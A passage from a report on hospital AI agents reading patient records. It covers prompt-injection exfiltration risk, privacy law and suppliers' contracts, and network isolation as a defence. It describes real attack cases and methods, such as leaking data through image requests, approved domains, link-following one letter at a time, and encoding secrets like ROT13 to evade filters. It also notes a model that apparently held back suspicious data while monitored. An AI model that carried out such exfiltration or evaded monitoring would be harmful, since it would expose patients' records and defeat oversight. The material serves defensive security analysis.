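In the best published result for a current product, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 running in Claude Code's auto mode, which blocks actions it classifies as harmful. Anthropic commissioned the test from Trajectory Labs in July 2026, and the attempts covered 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Willison would "love to believe" that this solves the problem for Claude Code's users but wants more independent confirmation. He suggests that auto mode might miss an attack through malicious downloaded software.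 Opus 5 also had the 10% failure rate in PromptArmor's test, so its perfect score here probably depends heavily on the software around it and the attacks that the testers chose.

The closest evidence in medicine comes from a study in *JAMA Network Open*, cited in Flare's *AI Enables Both Efficiency and a New Attack Surface in US Healthcare*. Prompt injections meant to make commercial models give patients dangerous recommendations succeeded in 94.4% of 216 simulated conversations. The study did not test theft, so it is a poor guide to how often an agent would send out a record, but medical subject matter evidently did not make those models cautious enough.

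### Can a filter catch the attack first?

Many suppliers sell detection filters that scan text for prompt injection before or after the model reads it. These filters often score well against a fixed list of known attacks, but real attackers can reword a failed attempt, as Radware's researchers did. An adaptive test, in which the attacker sees what happened and tries again, is therefore more useful.

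Filters do much worse on tests where the attacker adapts to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an automated attacker beat three detectors, Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time. It could see each detector's confidence score, which a stranger writing to a hospital normally could not. But human contestants also produced hundreds of successful attacks against the detectors. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), a strong adaptive attack succeeded 94% of the time with PromptGuard in place and 100% of the time with no defence. That attacker knew how the system and its defences worked, which the paper describes as unrealistic but useful as a worst case.

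*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks. Averaged over several defences on a small open model, the strongest fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the strongest adaptive attacks. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through as many as half of the adaptive ones.

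A stricter filter blocks more harmless text. This would be a problem in a hospital, because medical letters are full of legitimate instructions. A filter that blocked every sentence resembling a command might well block "stop warfarin before surgery".

Checks on what leaves the system have worked better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups against an attacker that developed new strategies over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that didn't fail used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user received it, and it let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

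Those secrets were planted in advance, so the code could presumably be written to look for them. A diagnosis is harder to recognise because an agent can reword it or, as in ShadowLeak, encode it. Limits on where data can go, such as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode or designs that track data as it moves through an agent, don't depend on recognising every attack.

### Small chances add up

Willison says a filter that stops 95% of attacks gets a failing grade by web security standards, because attackers can keep trying. Even a very low success rate can therefore be a problem.

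Let *p* be the chance that one hostile document succeeds, and *n* the number of hostile documents the agent reads. Each document fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.1%, far below the 2.4% measured for the most resistant model in PromptArmor's test, the chance of at least one success is about 10% over 100 hostile documents, 63% over 1,000 (1 − 0.999^1000) and more than 99% over 5,000. Only hostile documents count towards *n*, so a hospital that receives 1,000 ordinary letters a week doesn't face a 63% risk every week. But an attacker can send many messages at little cost.

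By the same formula, if the true success rate were 0.1% and the attempts were independent, 720 attempts would produce no successes about 49% of the time. The result of none in 720 is therefore good evidence against a success rate of several percent in those scenarios, but it can't rule out a rate of 0.1%.

Real attacks often violate the assumption of independence. If an attacker sends the same letter 1,000 times, text that fails once will probably fail again. If all the copies succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds stays at 0.1%. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one repeated, so it can include far fewer distinct ideas than attempts.

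At Opus 4.6's 17.8% chance per attempt, independent attempts would have passed 78.6% by the eighth try, but the real attacks took 200 tries to reach that rate, probably because some attacks or tasks were much easier than others. An attacker who learns from each failure can also raise *p* over time, and the formula then underestimates the risk. The 63% is therefore better read as an illustration of how quickly a small risk can grow than as a forecast.

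### Has anyone actually stolen records this way?

A sceptic could reply, largely correctly, that models are improving quickly and that almost all the known thefts were demonstrations by researchers.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and PromptArmor's figures support this, with the rate falling from 33.3% to 7.6%. Suppliers have also fixed most of the published flaws. Willison lists more than a dozen affected products from 2023 to early 2025 and says their makers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data left by.

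The public record contains few confirmed thefts. Microsoft knew of none through EchoLeak, and OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* lists no confirmed exploitation of ShadowLeak. However, OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) states that thefts occurred through a later ChatGPT flaw, which Radware also found and OpenAI patched in December 2025. This summary is weak evidence that criminals used the flaw, because an AI system wrote it and it gives no details of any victim.

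The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, still ranked prompt injection first among risks to language model applications in August 2026, based on the judgment of security practitioners. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that a ranking by raw incident counts would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP attributes the low count to security teams working hard to stop these attacks, so that fewer successful ones reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few criminals had tried.

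These thefts can also be hard to notice. A hospital hit by an attack like ShadowLeak might find nothing in its own network logs, and the specialist would still receive a normal summary. The small number of known cases is therefore only modestly reassuring, especially for a hospital that doesn't record which addresses its agent contacts.

New flaws also keep appearing in products with careful defences. In July 2026, Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul on Claude's web-fetching tool. Anthropic had prevented Claude from opening addresses it made up, which blocks the method used in ShadowLeak. But Claude could still follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul extracted a user's name, home city and employer by getting Claude to follow links that spelled them out one letter at a time. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages.

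Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for attacking AI agents through the content that agents read. A hospital that connects an agent this year will probably keep it for several years, so it has to plan for those tools as well as the attacks already recorded.

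## Do privacy law and suppliers' contracts require it?

Privacy law and suppliers' contracts usually don't require hospitals to block AI agents' internet access. Neither of the main privacy laws for medical records, HIPAA in the United States and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the European Union, requires it. Both make a hospital responsible for who receives its patients' data and for choosing security that suits the risk, and blocking the connection is one way to meet those duties. The EU will have a stricter rule for some research from 2029, when researchers who get health records through a new EU scheme will have to analyse them in a closed environment and may take out only data that identifies nobody.

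Suppliers' contracts come closer than privacy law to requiring a block. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic let hospitals put patient data into some of their AI products, but their terms exclude some features that use the internet. A hospital has to turn those features off or keep patient data out of them.

### HIPAA

HIPAA binds health insurers, nearly all US hospitals and doctors, and the companies that handle patient data for them. It covers protected health information (PHI), including information that doesn't name a patient but could reasonably be used to identify them.

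Whether HIPAA applies to the hospital agent's drug search depends on what the agent types. Under HIPAA's checklist, data stops being protected health information if the organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, most dates and nearly all places smaller than a state, and doesn't know of a way to identify the person from what remains. A search for "warfarin fluconazole interaction" easily passes, but a search for a clinic near the patient's village fails if it names the village. Adding "woman 71" to the drug search doesn't break the checklist, which only restricts ages over 89. But if the same account sends the drug and clinic searches within two minutes, the hospital might struggle to argue that nobody could connect them.

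The business associate agreement (BAA) that a hospital signs with a supplier must limit what the supplier may do with the data and require it to protect the data and report any breaches. It must also bind any subcontractors to the same restrictions and, where feasible, make the supplier return or destroy the data when the contract ends. A family doctor can send a referral letter to a specialist without a BAA, because HIPAA lets health professionals share information to treat a patient. Internet providers don't need one either, because they only carry the data. A search company can't rely on that exception, because it reads the query to answer it.

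HIPAA also has a "minimum necessary" standard, which requires an organisation to make reasonable efforts to use, request and disclose only the PHI it needs for the purpose. The standard exempts disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, so a family doctor can send a specialist a full history.

The treatment exemption covers only what a health care provider receives or requests. A search company isn't a health care provider, so the standard still applies to the drug search, even though the agent runs it for the specialist. The hospital has no good reason to include anything that the search doesn't need. This supports giving the agent a narrow search tool, but doesn't require the hospital to take the tool offline.

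HIPAA's Security Rule, which covers electronic protected health information, comes closest to addressing network settings. It requires a hospital to analyse the risks to its data and reduce them to a reasonable level, taking into account its size, its systems, the cost of each measure and how likely and serious the threats are. The rule lists safeguards such as access controls, activity logs and protection for data in transit, some of which are flexible. For example, a hospital that finds encryption unreasonable in its circumstances can document why and use an equivalent measure if that is reasonable.

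Nothing on the list requires a hospital to block software from the internet. The rule uses the word "isolating" for clearinghouses, which process medical bills. A clearinghouse that is part of a larger company must keep its PHI away from the rest of that company.

The risk analysis could still lead a hospital to block the connection. An agent might be able to read every patient's record, receive letters from strangers and browse the open web. After ShadowLeak, the hospital could hardly call data theft through that agent unforeseeable, and it would need to record how it had addressed the threat. The Security Rule lets the hospital choose the measure, which might be an allowlist, cached search or a full block.

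### The delayed revision of the Security Rule

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a proposal for a stricter Security Rule on 6 January 2025. According to *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*, a summary by the law firm Clark Hill, the proposal would make multi-factor authentication compulsory, expand encryption requirements and strengthen oversight of business associates, the suppliers that sign BAAs.

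The proposal would also require network segmentation, which means dividing a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others. This is closer to network isolation than anything in the current rule, but a hospital could segment its network thoroughly and still give an agent open access to the web. HHS also wrote in its explanation of the proposal that a risk analysis should consider how much PHI an AI tool can access and who receives the data.

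The proposed changes to the HIPAA security rule are not in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS moved its target date for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified it from "final rule stage" to "long term actions". The firm reads the new date as a sign that HHS has not abandoned the rule. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports nearly 5,000 public comments, and Clark Hill expects HHS may revise or delay some provisions. The existing rule remains fully enforceable in the meantime.

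The minimum necessary standard is in a different part of HIPAA, the Privacy Rule. In July 2026, Alston & Bird expected changes to the Privacy Rule in August (*HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027*, 2026), so a hospital should check the current text before it settles its policy.

### The GDPR

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, so it applies to an agent that reads mail or personnel files as well as one that reads medical records. Its data minimisation principle allows an organisation to process only personal data that is "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. Unlike HIPAA's minimum necessary standard, this principle has no exemption for medical treatment.

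The GDPR treats health data as a "special category", which organisations may not process unless one of several exceptions applies. The exception for medical care applies only if someone with a legal duty of secrecy, such as a doctor, handles the data or is responsible for it. The EU's Court of Justice interprets "health data" broadly. In its 2024 *Lindenapotheke* judgment, it held that the details customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription. A drug name in a search could therefore count as health data if the search also points to an identifiable patient.

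The law distinguishes controllers, which decide why and how to use data, from processors, which handle it on a controller's instructions. A hospital is a controller, and a model provider normally acts as its processor. The two need a contract that limits the provider to the hospital's documented instructions and bars it from using subcontractors without the hospital's authorisation. If a search company decides for itself how to use the searches it receives, it is a separate controller. The hospital then needs a legal ground for giving that company health data, and the exception for medical care would not suit that disclosure well.

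The GDPR's security duties resemble HIPAA's. An organisation has to choose measures appropriate to the risk, considering available technology and cost. The law gives examples, including encryption, regular security tests and replacing names with codes, but does not mention network isolation. A hospital that processes health data on a large scale also has to assess the risks in writing before it starts, and that assessment should cover the agent's internet access.

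The GDPR also requires additional legal safeguards for sending personal data outside the EU, and these vary with the destination. An agent with open web access could send a patient's details to a server in almost any country. The hospital wouldn't know which one beforehand, so it would be harder to have the right safeguards in place. An allowlist would let the hospital check each destination in advance.

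### Closed environments for research

The European Health Data Space regulation took effect in March 2025 and creates a common system for reusing health records in research, public health and policy. Permitted purposes include training and testing AI. A researcher applies to a public office called a health data access body, which can issue a permit for the records the project needs.

Article 73 allows access under such a permit only through a secure processing environment. The operator must limit access to people named in the permit, log what they access and use up-to-date measures to prevent anyone from copying or removing records. The regulation takes its definition of these environments from an earlier EU law, under which the operator must be able to supervise all processing, including downloads and exports. Researchers may download only non-personal data, such as anonymous statistics,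 and only after the access body has reviewed it.

These rules apply from 26 March 2029 to most kinds of health data and from 26 March 2031 to some others, including genetic data. The European Commission must set the detailed technical requirements by 26 March 2027.

An agent with an ordinary web search tool would be very hard to reconcile with Article 73, even though the article doesn't explicitly ban internet access. Each search would be an export that the access body had not reviewed. A model running on an outside company's servers would cause the same problem on a larger scale, because the agent would send that company the records themselves. In practice, the model would have to run inside the environment.

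The regulation covers the reuse of health data for purposes other than the patient's own care. It would apply to a university team studying warfarin complications across ten hospitals, but not to the agent that prepares the specialist's summary.

Closed research environments existed long before this regulation, and their operators check results in fairly standard ways. A researcher who wants to take out a table places it in a holding area and cannot release it alone. A trained staff member then checks for anything that could identify a patient, and approves the table, asks for changes or refuses it.

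Small numbers are the most obvious problem. A table that lists one patient with antiphospholipid syndrome in a village of 300 people comes close to identifying her. Many operators therefore set a minimum count. The US agency that runs Medicare, for example, doesn't allow counts from 1 to 10 in results published from its data. Checkers also compare tables. If one table shows 50 patients in a district and another shows 49 for the district excluding the village, the difference reveals the one patient in the village. This is another example of the mosaic effect, so a checker needs to know what the project has already released.

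OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on family doctors' records, goes further. Researchers write their analysis using made-up data, and the platform runs it on the real records, which they cannot browse. Staff check the summary results before release.

Checking by hand works because a research project might release only a few dozen tables in a year. An agent can run that many web searches in an afternoon, and staff would have to judge each one against all the earlier ones. Trained AI models are also difficult to check, because a model may have memorised parts of the records and nobody can tell whether it has by reading through it.

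### What three suppliers' contracts cover

A BAA rarely covers everything a supplier sells. The table compares the published terms of Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. An API is the interface a hospital's own programmers use to access a model. Zero data retention means the supplier normally stores nothing after the model has answered.

| Product | Does the BAA cover web search? | Who receives the search | Other internet access |
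|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | No | Microsoft's search engine, Bing, under separate terms | Agents added to Copilot may have their own terms |
| ChatGPT, ordinary Enterprise workspace | No | Possibly outside search companies | No PHI in code that can use the network |
| ChatGPT, healthcare or regulated workspace | Yes | OpenAI, using its own index | Excludes network access for code and browser use in the cloud |
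| OpenAI API | Only cached search with zero data retention | OpenAI, for cached search | Outside services follow their own policies |
| Claude Enterprise with HIPAA enabled | Yes | Anthropic and any search company it uses | Excludes network access for code |
| Claude API with HIPAA enabled | Yes | Anthropic and any search company it uses | Blocks web fetch and Anthropic's code execution tool |

Microsoft has the simplest exclusion. Copilot turns a user's request into a short Bing search, and Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms* exclude "any use of Bing within a Product" from its data protection addendum, the contract that sets out its duties when it handles customers' data. Microsoft also states that HIPAA compliance and its commitment to keep data within the EU do not apply to these searches. According to a 2025 Microsoft page, the BAA doesn't cover them either. For European hospitals,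 Microsoft acts as a separate controller of the searches, so the legal difficulty with independent search companies applies here too.

Microsoft does promise to treat the searches as confidential, not to use them for advertising profiles or to train its main AI models, and to remove details that identify the user and the organisation. Removing those details protects the specialist more than the patient. If Copilot writes the patient's name into a search, the name stays there after Microsoft removes the specialist's account details.

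In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks Copilot what a particular coworker decided about shipping a product. Copilot sends Bing the coworker's name and the subject of the decision, although only the company's files contain the answer. Microsoft also notes that Copilot may take search terms from a file the user has uploaded.

Copilot's web search is normally available unless an administrator turns it off. Administrators can also turn it off just for Work mode, where Copilot draws on the organisation's own data, and leave it on for general web questions. The specialist could then look up warfarin on the web and use Work mode to summarise the record without web search.

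OpenAI's terms depend on the kind of workspace. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists web search as a covered feature in ChatGPT for Healthcare and regulated Enterprise workspaces, where OpenAI does not send searches to outside companies such as Bing. It excludes browser use and network access when ChatGPT works in the cloud, as well as internet access for code that ChatGPT runs in a conversation. These excluded features are off by default, and administrators may turn them on only for work that does not involve protected health information (PHI).

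Anthropic says its BAA covers web search in its Enterprise product and its API. The BAA also covers code execution in the Enterprise product, but not network access or external websites. Web fetch, which opens a particular web address, is unavailable on the HIPAA-enabled API. It is also unavailable in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and its office agent, Cowork, once a hospital applies the HIPAA settings to them. Staff can still use connectors, but the BAA doesn't cover data sent to other companies through them.

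### Who receives the request matters most

All three suppliers offer hospitals some form of web search, but only two have contracts that cover it. The difference depends much more on who receives the search queries, and on what terms, than on whether the agent uses the web.

Whether OpenAI's business associate agreement (BAA) covers a web search containing protected health information (PHI) depends on the type of workspace. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), which applies to ordinary Enterprise workspaces, forbids PHI in web searches because the searches may go to outside search companies. In a regulated workspace, searches stay with OpenAI and the BAA covers them.

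On OpenAI's API, a single parameter can determine whether web search is eligible for a business associate agreement (BAA). According to OpenAI's *Your data*, live search is never eligible, but cached search can be if the customer also has zero data retention. ChatGPT may not show users a label when offline search is on, and OpenAI advises customers who need certainty to ask their account team.

Anthropic doesn't explain why its BAA covers search but not fetching, but the reason may be who receives the data. A search can go to one company that Anthropic has chosen. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic Trust Center*, found that Anthropic added Brave Search to its list of subprocessors, the subcontractors that handle customers' data, when it launched web search. A supplier can sign a contract with one search company, but not with every website an agent might fetch. Anthropic's *API and data retention*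 warns that website publishers may keep the addresses an agent requests, even when Anthropic itself retains nothing.

A supplier's contract can exclude a service that the supplier owns. Microsoft owns Bing but excludes it from the contract that protects Copilot's other data. Some exclusions don't involve outside recipients. Anthropic's BAA doesn't cover its API for storing files, and OpenAI's doesn't cover ChatGPT's improved memory, which draws on a user's past chats. A hospital therefore has to read the list of features, because it can't tell from a general rule which ones are covered.

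It also has to recheck the list from time to time. In January 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT Regulated Workspace Features* (2026) excluded the coding agent Codex from the covered features and warned that open internet access exposed it to prompt injection and data theft. By November, the list included Codex both in the cloud and on a user's own computer.

### Using a feature outside the BAA

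A hospital may use a feature that its BAA doesn't cover, as long as no PHI goes into it. In principle, the drug check could run through Copilot and Bing, because the words "warfarin fluconazole interaction" don't identify anyone.

The agent writes the search after reading the patient's record, and the tests described earlier give little reason to rely on an instruction to leave out identifying details. The hospital would have to use an agent that cannot see records, or a search tool that accepts only drug names. It could also avoid searching the internet by keeping its own searchable copies of public drug guidance.

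If PHI goes into an uncovered search, the hospital has probably disclosed it unlawfully. HIPAA presumes such a disclosure is a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the data was compromised. To show this, the hospital has to consider how identifiable the patient was, who received the data, whether anyone viewed it, and how far the hospital has since reduced the risk. A promise from the search company to delete the query would help, but without a BAA the hospital has no contractual right under HIPAA to demand such a promise.

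If it was a breach, the hospital must tell the patient within 60 days of discovering it and report it to HHS. The hospital must report breaches that affect 500 or more people promptly, and HHS publishes them. An agent makes a breach of that size more likely. If the agent prepares 40 summaries a day and puts identifying details into a search for each patient, one wrong setting could affect 1,200 people in 30 days.

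OpenAI's guide for ordinary Enterprise workspaces makes the customer "solely liable for any breach of HIPAA" that results from failing to disable the listed features, which include web search.

Staff can also unknowingly use tools that a BAA does not cover. Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans* explains that accepting the BAA on an Enterprise plan does not by itself cover Claude Code or Cowork, yet staff can still use either tool if the organisation has it turned on. Even after the hospital applies the extra settings, the BAA covers Claude Code in a terminal but not its extensions for two popular programming tools, which staff can still open. Anthropic's API gives firmer protection because it rejects requests that use an ineligible feature.

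### A covered feature can still be unsafe

A BAA sets out each party's duties but doesn't ensure that an agent behaves well. For example, Anthropic lists bypass permissions mode, which lets Claude Code act without asking the user for approval, as covered by its BAA. Anthropic says this means only that the BAA applies, and leaves each organisation to decide whether to allow the mode. OpenAI similarly warns in its guide that following the guide's advice does not ensure compliance with HIPAA.

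Web search covered by a BAA has the same limitation. If an agent puts a patient's name, age and diagnosis into a search of OpenAI's index, the BAA protects the information on OpenAI's servers, but the agent has still sent more than the drug check needs. A BAA also doesn't stop an agent from opening records unrelated to its task.

A supplier may also have permission to use covered data for its own purposes. Microsoft's terms for Dragon Copilot, an assistant for clinicians, instruct Microsoft to use customers' data to train and develop the product's AI models, with human review where needed. That data can include PHI, and Microsoft's BAA permits this use. A hospital that objects has to stop using the product. Blocking the agent's web access would not prevent this use, because Microsoft already holds the data.

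Anthropic's BAA for the API covers some tools that can reach the open internet. With one, computer use, Claude operates a computer through its screen, and with another it writes commands for a computer to run. Both tools act on machines that the customer provides, so the hospital's network settings determine where a patient's record can go. If those machines are connected to the internet, a command could send the record to any server. The BAA covers Anthropic's part of the work but would not bind whoever runs that server.

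## What does network isolation prevent, and how is it enforced?

Network isolation stops an agent's tools and code from sending patient data to computers the hospital has not approved, whether by mistake or because of an attack.

Organisations can enforce network isolation on the network the agent runs on, at a gateway between the agent and the internet, in the search tool, or in the application that displays the agent's answer. Each method stops different leaks, and often a different person has to set it up.

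### No route to the internet

The strictest method is to run the agent's tools on a machine that has no connection to the internet. The hospital agent could still reach the records system over the internal network. If it tried to search the web for warfarin, this would happen:

1. The model writes a request for a search.
2. The software around the model tries to open a connection.
3. The operating system or the hospital's network refuses, because no outside address is reachable.
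4. The software adds an error message to the context, and the agent carries on without the search.

Network isolation stops a careless search and a theft like ShadowLeak equally well, as long as the browsing tool runs on the disconnected machine. If the hospital owns the machine, its IT staff can cut the connection. If the tool runs on a supplier's servers, as it did in ShadowLeak, the hospital can only use the settings the supplier offers.

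A disconnected agent still needs software and reference material. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex first runs a setup stage with internet access to install the software the task needs. The system then removes any stored passwords and keys, and the agent starts work offline unless somebody has enabled access. A hospital could copy in its drug guidance while the machine holds no patient data, cut the connection, and only then let the agent read patient records.

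### A gateway that accepts only approved sites

A gateway, or proxy, is a program that every outbound request from the agent has to pass through. It forwards a request only if the destination is on an allowlist. Suppose a hospital's allowlist contains only the drug regulator's site. The agent can look up warfarin there, but if it follows an instruction in a referral letter to contact an attacker's server, the gateway refuses the request.

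The gateway only works if the agent has no way around it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how Claude Code runs commands in a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer. The sandbox can reach the internet only through a gateway running outside it, so a program that doesn't use the gateway can't connect to anything.

A small configuration mistake can remove network isolation. Codex's gateway for a user's own computer starts with an empty list of allowed sites, so it blocks every outside site until somebody adds one. But the gateway and network access have separate switches, and both are off by default. An administrator who turns on network access but forgets to turn on the gateway gives the agent's commands unrestricted access.

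The gateway also has to check every address in a chain of redirects. OpenAI warns that a link can start on a trusted site and immediately forward the request elsewhere, so checking only the first address can miss the real destination.

This kind of gateway checks where a request is going but not what it contains. Anthropic states that Claude Code's network filter restricts domains and does not otherwise inspect the traffic. If the hospital agent sends the regulator's site a search containing the patient's age, village and diagnosis, the gateway lets it through. An allowlist therefore protects better against theft than against careless searches, which may go to a site the hospital has approved.

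If the hospital runs the agent's environment, the hospital's security staff write the list. Otherwise, an administrator sets it in the supplier's product. In the cloud version of Codex, each environment has its own setting, so somebody has to check all of them.

### Stored pages in place of live ones

Cached search contacts no live website, so an attacker who runs a website about warfarin receives no data, even if the agent follows an instruction hidden in an old copy of the site. The company that stores the pages still receives the query.

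OpenAI can set up cached search for a whole ChatGPT workspace, or the workspace's administrator may be able to switch it on for particular staff. A programmer building an agent on OpenAI's systems chooses live, cached or no search. According to OpenAI, if the programmer leaves the search tool out, asking for a search in the prompt does not turn it on. An attacker's instruction in a letter the agent reads couldn't turn it on either.

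Cached search restricts only the search tool. Code that the agent runs may have its own connection, which must be blocked separately. The two settings can also affect each other. For example, Codex normally searches stored pages, but it switches to live search by default when a user gives it full access to the computer.

### No outside images or links in the answer

An agent's answer can leak data after the agent has finished working. In EchoLeak, data leaked through an image in Copilot's answer. Disconnecting the agent wouldn't have stopped that leak, because the employee's browser requested the image. A link can carry data in the same way, although somebody has to click it.

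The application that displays the answer can refuse to load such images. Microsoft (2025) says it blocked this route after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported it, and took similar steps against certain untrusted links. The application's maker usually has to add these protections, so a hospital should ask its supplier about them.

Some applications load images only from an approved list of sites, but those lists can be too broad. In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, Willison describes an attack on the email program Superhuman. A malicious email made its AI assistant send the contents of dozens of other messages, including medical ones, to an attacker's Google Form. Superhuman allowed images from the Google domain that hosts those forms, and a form can save data that arrives in an image request. Salesforce's list included an expired domain, which researchers registered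 and used to receive customer data. Both companies fixed the problem. Blocking all outside images avoids having to judge each site.

The rule also has to cover every program that shows the agent's text. In May 2026, Willison reported that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, and that images in those emails could leak data when the user opened them. The hospital agent saves its summary in the patient's record, so the records software needs the same rule if it can display images from the web.

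### The four settings in the hospital

The table shows how each setting, used alone, affects the agent that summarises the warfarin patient's record. The attack is a referral letter with hidden text requesting other patients' HIV results.

| Setting | Who sets it up | Paths closed | Paths left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No route to the internet | Hospital IT staff, or an administrator using the supplier's settings | The agent can't put patient details into a web search or send the HIV results to an attacker's server | An image in the summary can carry the results out through the specialist's browser |
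| Gateway with an allowlist | Hospital security staff or an administrator | The agent can't contact the attacker's server or any other unapproved site | Patient details can reach approved sites, and the image path stays open |
| Cached search | The supplier, an administrator or the programmer | Websites don't receive the agent's searches | The search provider receives them, other connected tools still work, and the image path stays open |
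| No outside images or links in the answer | The maker of the application | The specialist's browser doesn't send out data hidden in the summary | The agent can still search the live web and contact the attacker's server |

No single setting blocks every way data can leak, but combining settings blocks more of them. If the hospital disconnects the agent from the internet and also blocks outside images and links in its summaries, the hidden text in the letter can't cause the HIV results to leak by either route. Connected services such as email, and the model provider, still need separate attention.

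### Why the rule has to sit outside the model

A model can only generate a request for a web page. The gateway, which is separate software, either fetches the page or blocks the request. An attacker who deceives the model can change which addresses it requests, but the gateway checks every request against the same list of addresses and doesn't process the text used to deceive the model.

Microsoft distinguishes between probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails even though the model's behaviour is unpredictable. Telling the model to ignore commands in documents is a probabilistic defence.

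Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 test of the company's own staff in which only the second kind would have worked. A researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read a file of passwords and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

The instruction came from the user, so Claude had little reason to distrust it. Anthropic says a human contractor would have followed it too, and concludes that the only defences that work here are blocking the outgoing request and keeping the file out of the agent's reach. A specialist could just as easily paste in a prompt that looks helpful but came from a colleague's hacked email account.

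Asking a person to approve each request is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. A busy specialist would probably also pay less attention by the end of a clinic.

A network block is still needed even with the models that best resist prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that none of 129 browser test scenarios led to a successful attack on Claude Opus 5. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. A network block is also easier to verify than a model's resistance, because a hospital can check it in a minute by trying to open a website from the agent's machine, but can't test a model on every letter an attacker might write.

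A rule outside the model can still fail if the software has a fault or the model gets someone to lift it. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides which commands run inside it, and Anthropic warns that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click could let a command run unprotected. In the original version of Anthropic's Cowork, the whole agent ran inside a sealed virtual computer, and nothing outside could grant an exception. A hospital should aim for the same arrangement, with only its network staff able to change the allowlist.

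### Two experiments with and without a block

Two experiments from 2026 measured how often an agent leaks a secret with and without restrictions on where it can send data. Neither used medical records.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, asked an agent to summarise a web page containing instructions to send a secret key from the agent's context to the attacker. With no protection, the agent contacted the attacker's server in 88% of 480 runs, which used different versions of the attack. In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary the user saw looked harmless.

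The researchers then took one version of the attack and ran it 30 times against each of several defences.

| Defence | Agent tried to contact the attacker | Request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web pages | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Labels marking web text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both the instruction and the labels | 56.7% | 56.7% |
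| Allowlist | 100% | 0% |

With the allowlist in place, the attack deceived the model in all 30 runs but never succeeded. A sample that small can't rule out the allowlist failing up to about 10% of the time. This uncertainty matters less for an allowlist than for a model, because the software applies the same rule on each run.

Lan and colleagues used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and put the secret directly into its context, so the 88% probably overstates the danger to a current product. But they also made the attack easier to block by choosing an attacker's domain that was obviously not on the list. An attacker who can receive data through an approved site would be harder to stop.

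The paper also tested filters that look for secrets in outgoing requests, and these let nothing through either. Those results are harder to trust because the agent tried to send the secret in only 23% of runs with one filter and in none with another, even though the filters acted only after the model had written its request. The paper suggests that the model avoided suspicious-looking data when monitoring was active, but doesn't explain how the model could have known about the monitoring.

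*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested such filters much harder. The researchers gave an agent a made-up secret and a web page designed to extract it. GPT-4o ignored ten plainly worded kinds of attack. When the page described the secret as a routine technical field, such as a signature the request needed, GPT-4o leaked it 40% of the time overall and every time with two of the wordings.

Rahman and Kim then asked the model to disguise the secret, for example by writing it backwards. Without a filter, the model leaked the secret in 56.7% of trials. A filter that searched for the exact secret only reduced this to 50.0%. A filter that could undo the disguises the researchers expected caught all of them, but in every trial it missed ROT13, a simple code that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet.

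An allowlist doesn't need to recognise the secret, so encoding the secret in a new way makes no difference. Rahman and Kim report a 0% leak rate for the allowlist, but they acknowledge that this follows from their definitions. They counted a leak only when the secret went to an unapproved site, and an allowlist blocks all unapproved sites. Their results are therefore useful as evidence about the filters rather than the allowlist.

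GPT-4o is an old model, and the agent took only one step per trial. All 48 valid attempts against the ChatGPT product with similar pages also failed, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. The 40% figure is therefore weak evidence about current products, but newer models can encode text at least as well as GPT-4o, so the filters are probably still weak.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

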